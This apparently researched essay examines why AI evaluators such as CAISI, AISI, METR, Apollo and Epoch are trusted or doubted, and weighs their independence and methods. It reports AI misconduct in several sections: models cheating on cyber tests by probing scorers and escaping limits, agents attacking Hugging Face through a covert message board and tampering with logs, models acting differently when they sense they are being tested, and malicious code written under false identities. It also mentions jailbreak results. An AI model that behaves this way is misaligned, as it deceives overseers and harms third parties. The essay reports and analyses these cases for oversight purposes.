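### American reports on Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models did worse, especially on security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick, whose department had run the tests, presented the results as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

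CAISI's mandate gives sceptics a reason to expect such a result, and a "fail" from an evaluator biased towards failing foreign models is weak evidence. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so researchers who doubt CAISI can repeat many of its tests. They can't do the same for most of the claims Anthropic and OpenAI make about their models before release. The evaluator's identity should therefore matter less for CAISI's reports on Chinese models than for most other government evaluations.

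Another country's institute can also provide a check. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI's own study of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI therefore agrees that the Chinese models are behind, but it has also reported that they are catching up, which is less flattering to the US. Britain is a close ally of the US, so AISI isn't neutral, but it has less national pride at stake. By Goldman's principle, AISI's agreement adds evidence as long as it could have noticed a mistake by CAISI.

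### What CAISI publishes and whom it answers to

CAISI's choice of what to publish may affect its credibility more than any single test. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a June report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out in July, and CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 some time after that model's release on 16 June, so ABC News slightly overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. More recently, NIST asked for comments on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it.

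Both of those assessments are of Chinese models. If CAISI is still testing American models and keeping the results private, the public sees a selective record, much as doctors did when drug companies published mainly their successful trials. CAISI could have an honest reason to withhold a report on an American model, such as sensitive details about hacking. But the lack of a published report doesn't mean the model passed.

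Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials told ABC News that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that CAISI might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

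Critics and supporters both discussed the institution, and neither side pointed to a flaw in a particular test. The critics' fear still matters to how far anyone should believe CAISI, because toning down bad results lowers *r* in the Bayesian calculation. More money might raise *d*, but better tests would help readers little if the White House decided which hazards they heard about.

### The five models that cheated

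AISI's best-known finding of 2026 was about cheating in its cyber tests, where a model looks for a hidden piece of text, called a flag, within set limits. AISI counts a shortcut to the goal as cheating if it goes outside those limits or breaks the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates for five models over 475 runs each. The ranges in the last column are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from those figures.

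| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 6–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5–10% |

Some models searched the web for answers, and others got round the limits of their test environment or probed the software scoring them. When asked afterwards, the models said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong.

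The evidence that all five models cheated is much stronger than the evidence for their ranking. Most neighbouring models in the table differ by less than chance could produce, and runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty ranges are probably wider. The difference between the two companies is larger, with OpenAI's models cheating in about 12.7% of runs on average and Anthropic's in about 8.5%.

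The reaction, documented mainly in the press, was to the result. Constantin's article gives AISI's definition, the number of runs and some of the tactics, so readers could learn something about the method. But it also calls AISI "the UK's AI safety watchdog", although AISI had dropped "safety" from its name 17 months earlier and can't compel or punish anyone. Readers may have taken the finding as a regulator's verdict, just as many people think FDA approval guarantees more than it does.

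There are good reasons to believe the finding whatever one thinks of AISI. CAISI has separately written about AI agents cheating on evaluations, so AISI is unlikely to have invented the result. Invention is the main worry with a report of failure, since an institute whose budget depends on AI being risky could have a reason to make one up. The finding is also awkward for evaluators, including AISI, because undetected cheating makes their tests less accurate. A model that finds the flag by looking up the answer can seem better at hacking than it is.

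### Government tests in company system cards

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card for o1 but did not include the results, so readers of the card had to consult the institutes' own report to learn what the two governments had found.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for business readers, covers the only two detailed evaluations AISI had released at that time. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well on biology but had less robust safeguards than other models, and that AISI had found several ways round them. So at least one journalist discussed the testers' findings once they had published enough detail. AISI had also tested 22 models without naming them and found that all were vulnerable to jailbreaks.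 Such a finding is informative about the industry but can't help anyone choose between two products or check a particular company's safety claim.

Critics did examine the method after AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. Transformer's article on the test criticised the arrangement between companies and government testers, which had left AISI unable to check OpenAI's final safeguards. Critics can make this kind of complaint without distrusting AISI, but they need details of what the evaluator could and couldn't test. A line in a system card saying that an institute took part doesn't provide them.

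### Who gets to test first

AISI's access to American models came into question in September 2026. Kelly reported that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, released at the start of the month. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. This is the office of Cairncross, who has a say in running the American institute and so also had influence over which models AISI could test.

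*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior American official's explanation that the aim of the request was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked for the reason, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed that the US had made the request, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic had written in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

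A model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, so the Americans have a case for fixing those flaws before more people get access. But the official's claim about a standing policy is harder to reconcile with the fact that AISI had regularly tested American models before release. Both could be true if American testers had usually finished early enough for AISI to test them too.

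None of the reported comments from Washington criticised AISI's tests. The issue was AISI's nationality, and the same methods would have been acceptable from an American evaluator. Getting models only after release still affected rigour, because AISI couldn't find a hazard in time for the developer to fix it before release. Readers of safety claims about those models lost a well-funded independent check for reasons unrelated to its quality.

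The request lasted only a few weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models. When asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers.

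### AISI reports its own failure

A few weeks before the dispute, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its critics a possible argument about its methods. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* came out on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed the problem. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests live and review how it designs them before resuming. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most testing. Three weeks later, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why the models had behaved as they did and reported that they had caused no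 real-world harm.

In theory, such a disclosure could raise or lower trust in AISI. It is an admission against interest, so it should raise readers' estimate of AISI's honesty, but it should also lower their estimate of how safely AISI runs dangerous tests. It is weaker evidence of whether AISI can detect hazards, and the incident did reveal something about the models. AISI may deserve only part of the credit for honesty, since the people affected could have gone public themselves.

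There is little direct evidence of which effect was stronger. In its headline, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, iTnews presented Anthropic's model as the culprit and mentioned AISI's part only as "UK cyber test". This suggests that some of the blame went to the developer, although one headline is weak evidence. AISI also described the episode as one of several in the industry, including some at other organisations, which may have made the failure seem less specific to AISI.

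The British government continued to support the institute. AISI says it has a key role in the work on standards for the most capable AI systems that the prime minister announced on 22 September, and Narayan defended its access to American models. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still called AISI "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found and the adoption of its testing tools by AI safety non-profits. Because these reasons concern the quality of its work, theirs is one of the few assessments of either institute based mainly on method. But ministers had already invested heavily in AISI, and the views of two commentators can't be taken as those of their whole profession.

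The official who explained the September American request to Politico gave the companies' nationality as the reason, although the disclosure could also have made a government reasonably hesitate to send its most capable models to a laboratory whose test agents had just got out of hand. Washington dropped the request less than two weeks after AISI announced its repairs. The repairs may have helped, but Narayan credited close work with the US and a recent summit that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

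## Why are independent AI evaluators believed or doubted?

AISI had a minister to lobby for its access to American models, but evaluators outside government have no such advocate, and developers can refuse them access. Many of the doubts about these evaluators come from this dependence on developers. Others concern their funding and politics, or how much anyone can learn from existing tests.

### Who pays them and what access they get

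According to TIME, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop AI evaluations. METR had no formal agreements with developers in its early years, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. Its access has grown a lot since then. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. METR first gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published.

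METR, a non-government evaluator, relies mainly on donations. Its *Updates* page announced about $71 million of new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, which is itself a government evaluator.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, charges for its work. Epoch AI, a non-profit that publishes benchmarks and data on AI, accepts donations and takes on paid projects. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan, a security start-up, also test models. The table is based on the rules on METR's website, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Funders* page.

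| Evaluator | What it gets from AI companies | Its rules on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of models, but no money | Takes no donations from employees of the leading AI companies; discloses conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Fees never depend on the result; takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests; staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation |
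| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Discloses sponsorship and data access agreements; considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner |

Epoch depends heavily on one donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given it about $48 million since 2022, roughly 95% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

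The evaluators are also linked to each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both METR and Epoch, and METR was one of Epoch's clients in 2025. Agreement between the two can still add evidence, but a reader who suspects a shared funder of bias should not treat them as unconnected sources.

"External testing" also covers several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes among independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try out a model. Someone who reviews OpenAI's methods can identify a bad design but may not run any tests.

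### The objections to who they are

In September 2026 the White House wanted the AI industry to find ways to police itself, but nobody had settled who would do the testing. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

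These two complaints imply opposite biases. Critics of effective altruism tend to think it makes people too ready to see danger from AI, whereas close ties to a company should make an evaluator too lenient. Suppose a reader who can't tell which bias METR has assumes that it reports a test's true result 70% of the time and otherwise reports "pass" or "fail" with equal probability. With the same strong test as before (*d* = 0.9), a pass raises the reader's belief that a model is safe from 60% to 85%, and a fail lowers it to 26%. With an honest evaluator, the figures would be 93% and 8%. Even a reader who takes both complaints seriously should therefore learn a lot from METR's results when its test is good.

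Some of METR's findings have favoured developers and others haven't. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's low rating of the risk from automated research in Mythos 5.1, a rating that an evaluator determined to raise the alarm could have disputed. METR also published findings about OpenAI's agents that an evaluator determined to please developers would be very unlikely to have published.

The complaints about company ties are more specific. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano used to run the research centre where METR began, and METR once listed him as an adviser. A spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say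 that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

The first reply addresses the charge that he held the post during the investigation. The second is that the ties exist but are worth having. In terms of the earlier calculation, former employees may raise *d* because they know where to look, but any loyalty they still feel would lower *r*. Nobody has measured either effect.

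Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, as long as these made up less than half its funding. It has since ruled out donations from employees of the leading companies, but it still relies on free use of their models. Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in longer-established industries. An evaluator that charges fees can lose a client by reporting bad news, while METR can lose access to models, which it needs just as much.

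### The objections to how they test

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Krywko points out that no standard defines a rigorous audit of an AI company. The article was prompted by a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators at Anthropic would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

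Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who work alongside a company's staff and join them for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

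So giving evaluators more access, the obvious way to make tests more rigorous, could make them less independent. The earlier calculation suggests how much independence would be worth giving up. If working inside the company tripled a test's chance of catching an unsafe model, from 30% to 90%, the evaluator's honesty would have to fall from 0.95 to about 0.3 before a reported pass became as weak as it was without the extra access. Friendships would have to reduce honesty a great deal to outweigh a gain that large, but they could easily outweigh a small one. More access also doesn't guarantee better results, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

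Companies may also provide less access than they announce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

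Limited testing time is another problem. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statement that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. TheNote's *The people testing AI for danger* adds that companies often limit how fast outside researchers can query a model, which makes a short testing period even less adequate.

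The evaluator's identity can also affect how the model behaves. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models behaved differently on the same task depending on who they thought they were talking to. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones don't, which would make the problem harder for testers to notice. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use can't reveal new problems before they happen.

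Evaluators largely accept these criticisms. Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem of models adapting to their testers. METR warned in its comments on o3 that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage its risks. Evaluators have disputed complaints about their ties much more than complaints about their methods, perhaps because they look careful when they admit a method's limits but would make everything they publish suspect if they admitted a bias.

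Some critics of the tests have interests of their own. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out important measures, such as how often models introduce security flaws into software. He may well be right, but Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its own clients and could gain if customers thought other evaluations inadequate.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

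In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers it kept private. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch also acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

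Nobody appears to have measured how far confidence fell, but researchers and contributors complained publicly. Their complaints had some basis, even though the problems were as difficult as before. A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the model had no unfair help with the questions, and a developer that has the answers could help a model without training on them directly. For instance, it could test several versions of the model on the problems and announce the best score.

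The disclosure therefore gave readers a reason to doubt o3's result, and any comparison between OpenAI's models and those of companies without the same access, but almost no reason to doubt the score of a Google model or the quality of the mathematics. Dismissing the whole benchmark because OpenAI had paid for it would have been the *ad hominem* error described earlier.

Epoch's main safeguard was a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. If a model does much worse on these than on the rest, it has probably benefited from earlier access to the rest. With 50 hidden problems, a model whose true success rate is 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% by chance. Epoch could therefore catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but would probably miss a slight advantage.

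The secrecy did separate damage because readers learned that Epoch AI had been willing to sign a contract that hid a relevant fact, and they had to wonder about its other agreements. This is a reason to lower *r* for Epoch's work in general, at least until it changed its practice. Epoch now says it is committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. It lists its work with OpenAI on developing FrontierMath and on a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving contributed $70,000 towards improving the benchmark.

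A company would want a high score on FrontierMath, which measures mathematical ability, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that saw the questions on such a safety test in advance could train a model to refuse or fail them without removing the underlying danger. A safety claim based on the result would then err in the more harmful direction, by understating the danger.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

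In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

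The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Many also looked for ways to tamper with the records of their actions.

These findings embarrassed OpenAI, but METR did not assess the company's conduct. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs from the review. The most damaging admission about OpenAI's monitoring came from the company's own separate report, which said that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

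The day before it reached the agreement, METR published a description of what investigators of such incidents need. The table compares the main items, as listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, with what METR got.

| Access METR thought necessary | Access METR had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model behind the other 95% |
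| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | Outside the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use the internal model either. OpenAI shared transcripts more freely. The investigators began with about 285 that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. They checked its coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking in it for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

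A more serious weakness of the analysis was that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR said it could not rule out that the agents had lied. The broad findings are therefore safer to rely on than the explanations of why a particular agent acted as it did.

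OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 of free model use for the investigation. It could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR added that it had known a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. The footnote is a rare direct account of how dependence on access can affect a report, and METR had an interest in denying any such effect.

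OpenAI kept working with METR afterwards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One company's tolerance after one report is weak evidence that evaluators can criticise developers safely, especially since OpenAI was under public pressure to show that it welcomed scrutiny.

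### How people received the investigation

Much of the press treated METR's findings as established. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described the agents' "organization" in dramatic detail and mentioned that the outside team had spent six days on the investigation. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* suggested it might be time to listen to the industry's calls for a slowdown. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

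Forlini told readers more about the method, explaining that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited it to a few days in July, and that the investigators had read the agents' reasoning. But she called METR and Redwood "independent research firms" without mentioning that OpenAI could redact their report. Her readers would know roughly what evidence METR had seen but would probably overestimate its freedom to publish.

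Readers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, focused on the report's method and terms. Commenting on the version posted there, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that the team was too small, the dates too narrow and the list of permitted questions too short. The same reader thought that using one of the models involved to analyse the transcripts would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time, but thought the team had done "a great job" and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. A third called the report limited but much better than only the company's own account.

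METR's standing seems to have protected the investigators from suspicion, but these readers still found gaps in the investigation, which they could do because METR had described its limits in detail. Their complaint about OpenAI's control is also hard to classify as a matter of either identity or rigour. OpenAI could use its right to redact to hide a bad finding, which lowers *r*, while the restrictions on dates and questions made some hazards impossible to find, which lowers *d*.

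Arnold and Llerena, whom Common Dreams quotes, similarly complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal investigator that had legal powers and could still work with experts such as METR, so they too were objecting to the terms of the examination rather than to the examiners.

### Do experts, officials and journalists use different arguments?

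The reported comments suggest that experts and officials focus on different things. Experts mostly discussed access, scope and how models behave under test. The White House officials in Curi's article talked about who the evaluators were close to, and Curi reports no criticism from them of any particular METR test. The dispute over AISI's early access was similar.

It is harder to tell whether legislators trust evaluators for their identity or their rigour. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records that a Senate subcommittee invited METR's president to testify about the incident on 30 September. The invitation shows that senators considered METR worth hearing, but the reason could have been its reputation, its report or the fact that few other outsiders had seen the evidence. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing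 us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong. Lawmakers who don't yet know how a test can fail have little besides an evaluator's identity to judge it by.

How journalists judge evaluators seems to depend mostly on the subject of the article. Articles about what AI agents had done often used a label such as "independent" or "outside team" instead of discussing the method. When the evaluators themselves were the subject, reporters examined both their independence and their methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, questions the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), published a month before the outlet's list of METR's "craziest discoveries", covered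 both evaluators' dependence on companies' cooperation and the difficulty of testing models that can detect when they are being watched.

This evidence comes from a small number of articles and comments. LessWrong's readers are more interested in technical detail than most experts are, and many share METR's concerns about AI, which may be why they criticised its terms but not its motives. Experts also use arguments about identity, as Chiodo and Edwards did when they warned about auditors befriending staff. Officials who object to METR's ties may privately doubt its tests or dislike the regulation its findings could encourage.

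## What do AI companies gain by choosing who vouches for them?

Readers who judge an evaluation mainly by the evaluator's name, such as METR or AISI, can't tell a thorough test from a quick one. Developers usually decide who tests their models before release, for how long and on what terms. They can therefore get some of the credit for a thorough test without having one, and the earlier Bayesian calculation gives a rough estimate of how much credibility they gain.

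### The value of a test that readers can't see

Suppose a trusted evaluator reports results honestly 95% of the time. It runs a shallow test that catches 30% of unsafe models, but readers assume it ran a deep one that catches 90%. A reported pass then raises their belief that the model is safe from 60% to 91%, when the evidence justifies only 67%. An unsafe model also has a 70% chance of passing the shallow test, compared with 10% for the deep one. A safe model passes either test 95% of the time, so its developer gets no extra credit for choosing the deep test unless readers can tell which test was run.

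A company can also commission several tests and publish only a pass. With three deep tests whose errors are unrelated, an unsafe model's chance of passing at least one rises from 10% to 27%. Readers who see only that pass, don't know about the other tests and consider the evaluator completely honest will be 93% confident that the model is safe, but they should be only 85% confident. With three shallow tests, an unsafe model passes at least one 97% of the time, so a published pass should raise readers' confidence only from 60% to 61%. Repeated testing helps an unsafe model less if the tests share weaknesses.

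The table below shows how likely readers think a model is to be safe, averaged over many models, 60% of which are safe. The evaluator is completely honest and tests each model once. Readers think every test is deep, and their estimate stays at 60% if they hear nothing.

| | Company publishes every result | Company publishes only passes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep test | 60% | 80% |
| Shallow test | 81% | 88% |

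When tests are deep and companies publish every result, readers' average belief is accurate because the increases after passes and the decreases after failures cancel out. This holds for any test that readers understand, so a company can't raise average belief by choosing among such tests, only by exploiting what readers can't see. Hiding failures and passing off a shallow test as a deep one each raise average belief by about 20 percentage points, and doing both raises it by 28.

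A company can raise the *r* that readers assume by picking a trusted evaluator. Limited access and short deadlines lower *d*, and withholding bad results lowers the true *r*. A company can also set the scope so that the test leaves out an important hazard, or cite a respected evaluator's narrow test as if it supported a broad claim. Even an excellent test for one hazard is no evidence about a hazard it doesn't cover. All these choices can also have innocent explanations. Launch dates limit testing time, and giving more outsiders access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak.

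### Lizzeri's certifier

The table assumes that readers draw no conclusion from silence. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) analysed a market in which buyers do draw conclusions from it, and found that they could still learn very little from a certificate. In his model, sellers know the quality of their products but buyers don't. A certifier, which can discover the quality, announces in advance what it will disclose and charges every seller the same fee.

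Suppose products are worth between £0 and £100, with every value equally likely. The certifier gives a certificate to anyone who pays and discloses nothing else. If buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless, they will pay nothing for them, but they will pay £50, the average value, for certified ones. Every seller will therefore accept a fee just under £50. A certifier that disclosed exact values would earn an average of only £12.50 per seller, because its best fee would be £25 and only sellers with products worth more than £50 would pay it.

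Lizzeri concludes that a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality meets a minimum standard. In this example, the standard is so low that everyone meets it. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

His model fits a commercial auditor better than METR, which takes no fees from developers and doesn't fully control what it discloses. But it shows how a company could benefit from being "tested by METR" even if this gave readers no information, as long as they would be suspicious of a company without it. Reporters noticed when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without testing by AISI. The hopeful result about competition also depends on buyers knowing what each certifier discloses. If readers can't tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, competition for developers' business could favour the lenient one.

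### How Anthropic and OpenAI report outside tests

Anthropic cited METR for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 much as it later did for Mythos 5.1. In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and that its abilities were on trend, and that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". METR (2026) called its work a preliminary evaluation. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A little extra evidence from Anthropic supported METR's view that progress was roughly on trend.

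Anthropic's sentence was therefore accurate, but someone who read only it would not guess that METR's tests had failed to find the model's limits, or that METR had relied partly on Anthropic's information.

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It considered whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during Opus 5.5's development. As with Mythos 5.1, METR did not set out to check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Its summary also included no assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR tested Opus 5.5, but that would not be evidence that the model is honest or obedient.

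A test can also be out of date. METR's observations in the Mythos 5.2 card dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release, and concerned an early version of the model. METR had finished its much deeper inquiry in the meantime and referred readers of its website to that instead.

OpenAI makes less use of evaluators' names. In the opening overview of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI mentions external testing but names no evaluator. Later in the card, it reports results from five named organisations, including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, an AI security company. It also reports results from four unnamed firms.

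| Tester of GPT-6 Astra | Access or type of test | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Simulated tasks; limited time for tests of how easily people can monitor the model | Astra attacked targets outside its task in some runs; it has abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning | Few cases of deception, but Astra often recognised that it was in a test |
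| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards | Safeguards did not refuse 17% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should |
| Irregular | Three sets of hacking challenges | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, but beat no fully hardened target |
| Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks using hidden instructions | An estimated 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
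| Four unnamed firms | Feedback on which safeguards had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Some of these findings are unfavourable. In AISI's simulations, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created false identities to get the code accepted. It took actions like these in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In OpenAI's test of whether Astra would attack an unauthorised target, it never did. Readers of the overview would learn that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but not that AISI had seen it go outside that scope. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed and AISI reported no result for the predecessor. Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and AISI was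 unsure how much this had affected Astra's behaviour.

Apollo's work is a good example of a respected evaluator running a short test. In one task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and the model often recognised tests, so Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. OpenAI printed that warning in the card, so readers who reach it have no good reason to rely on Apollo's name.

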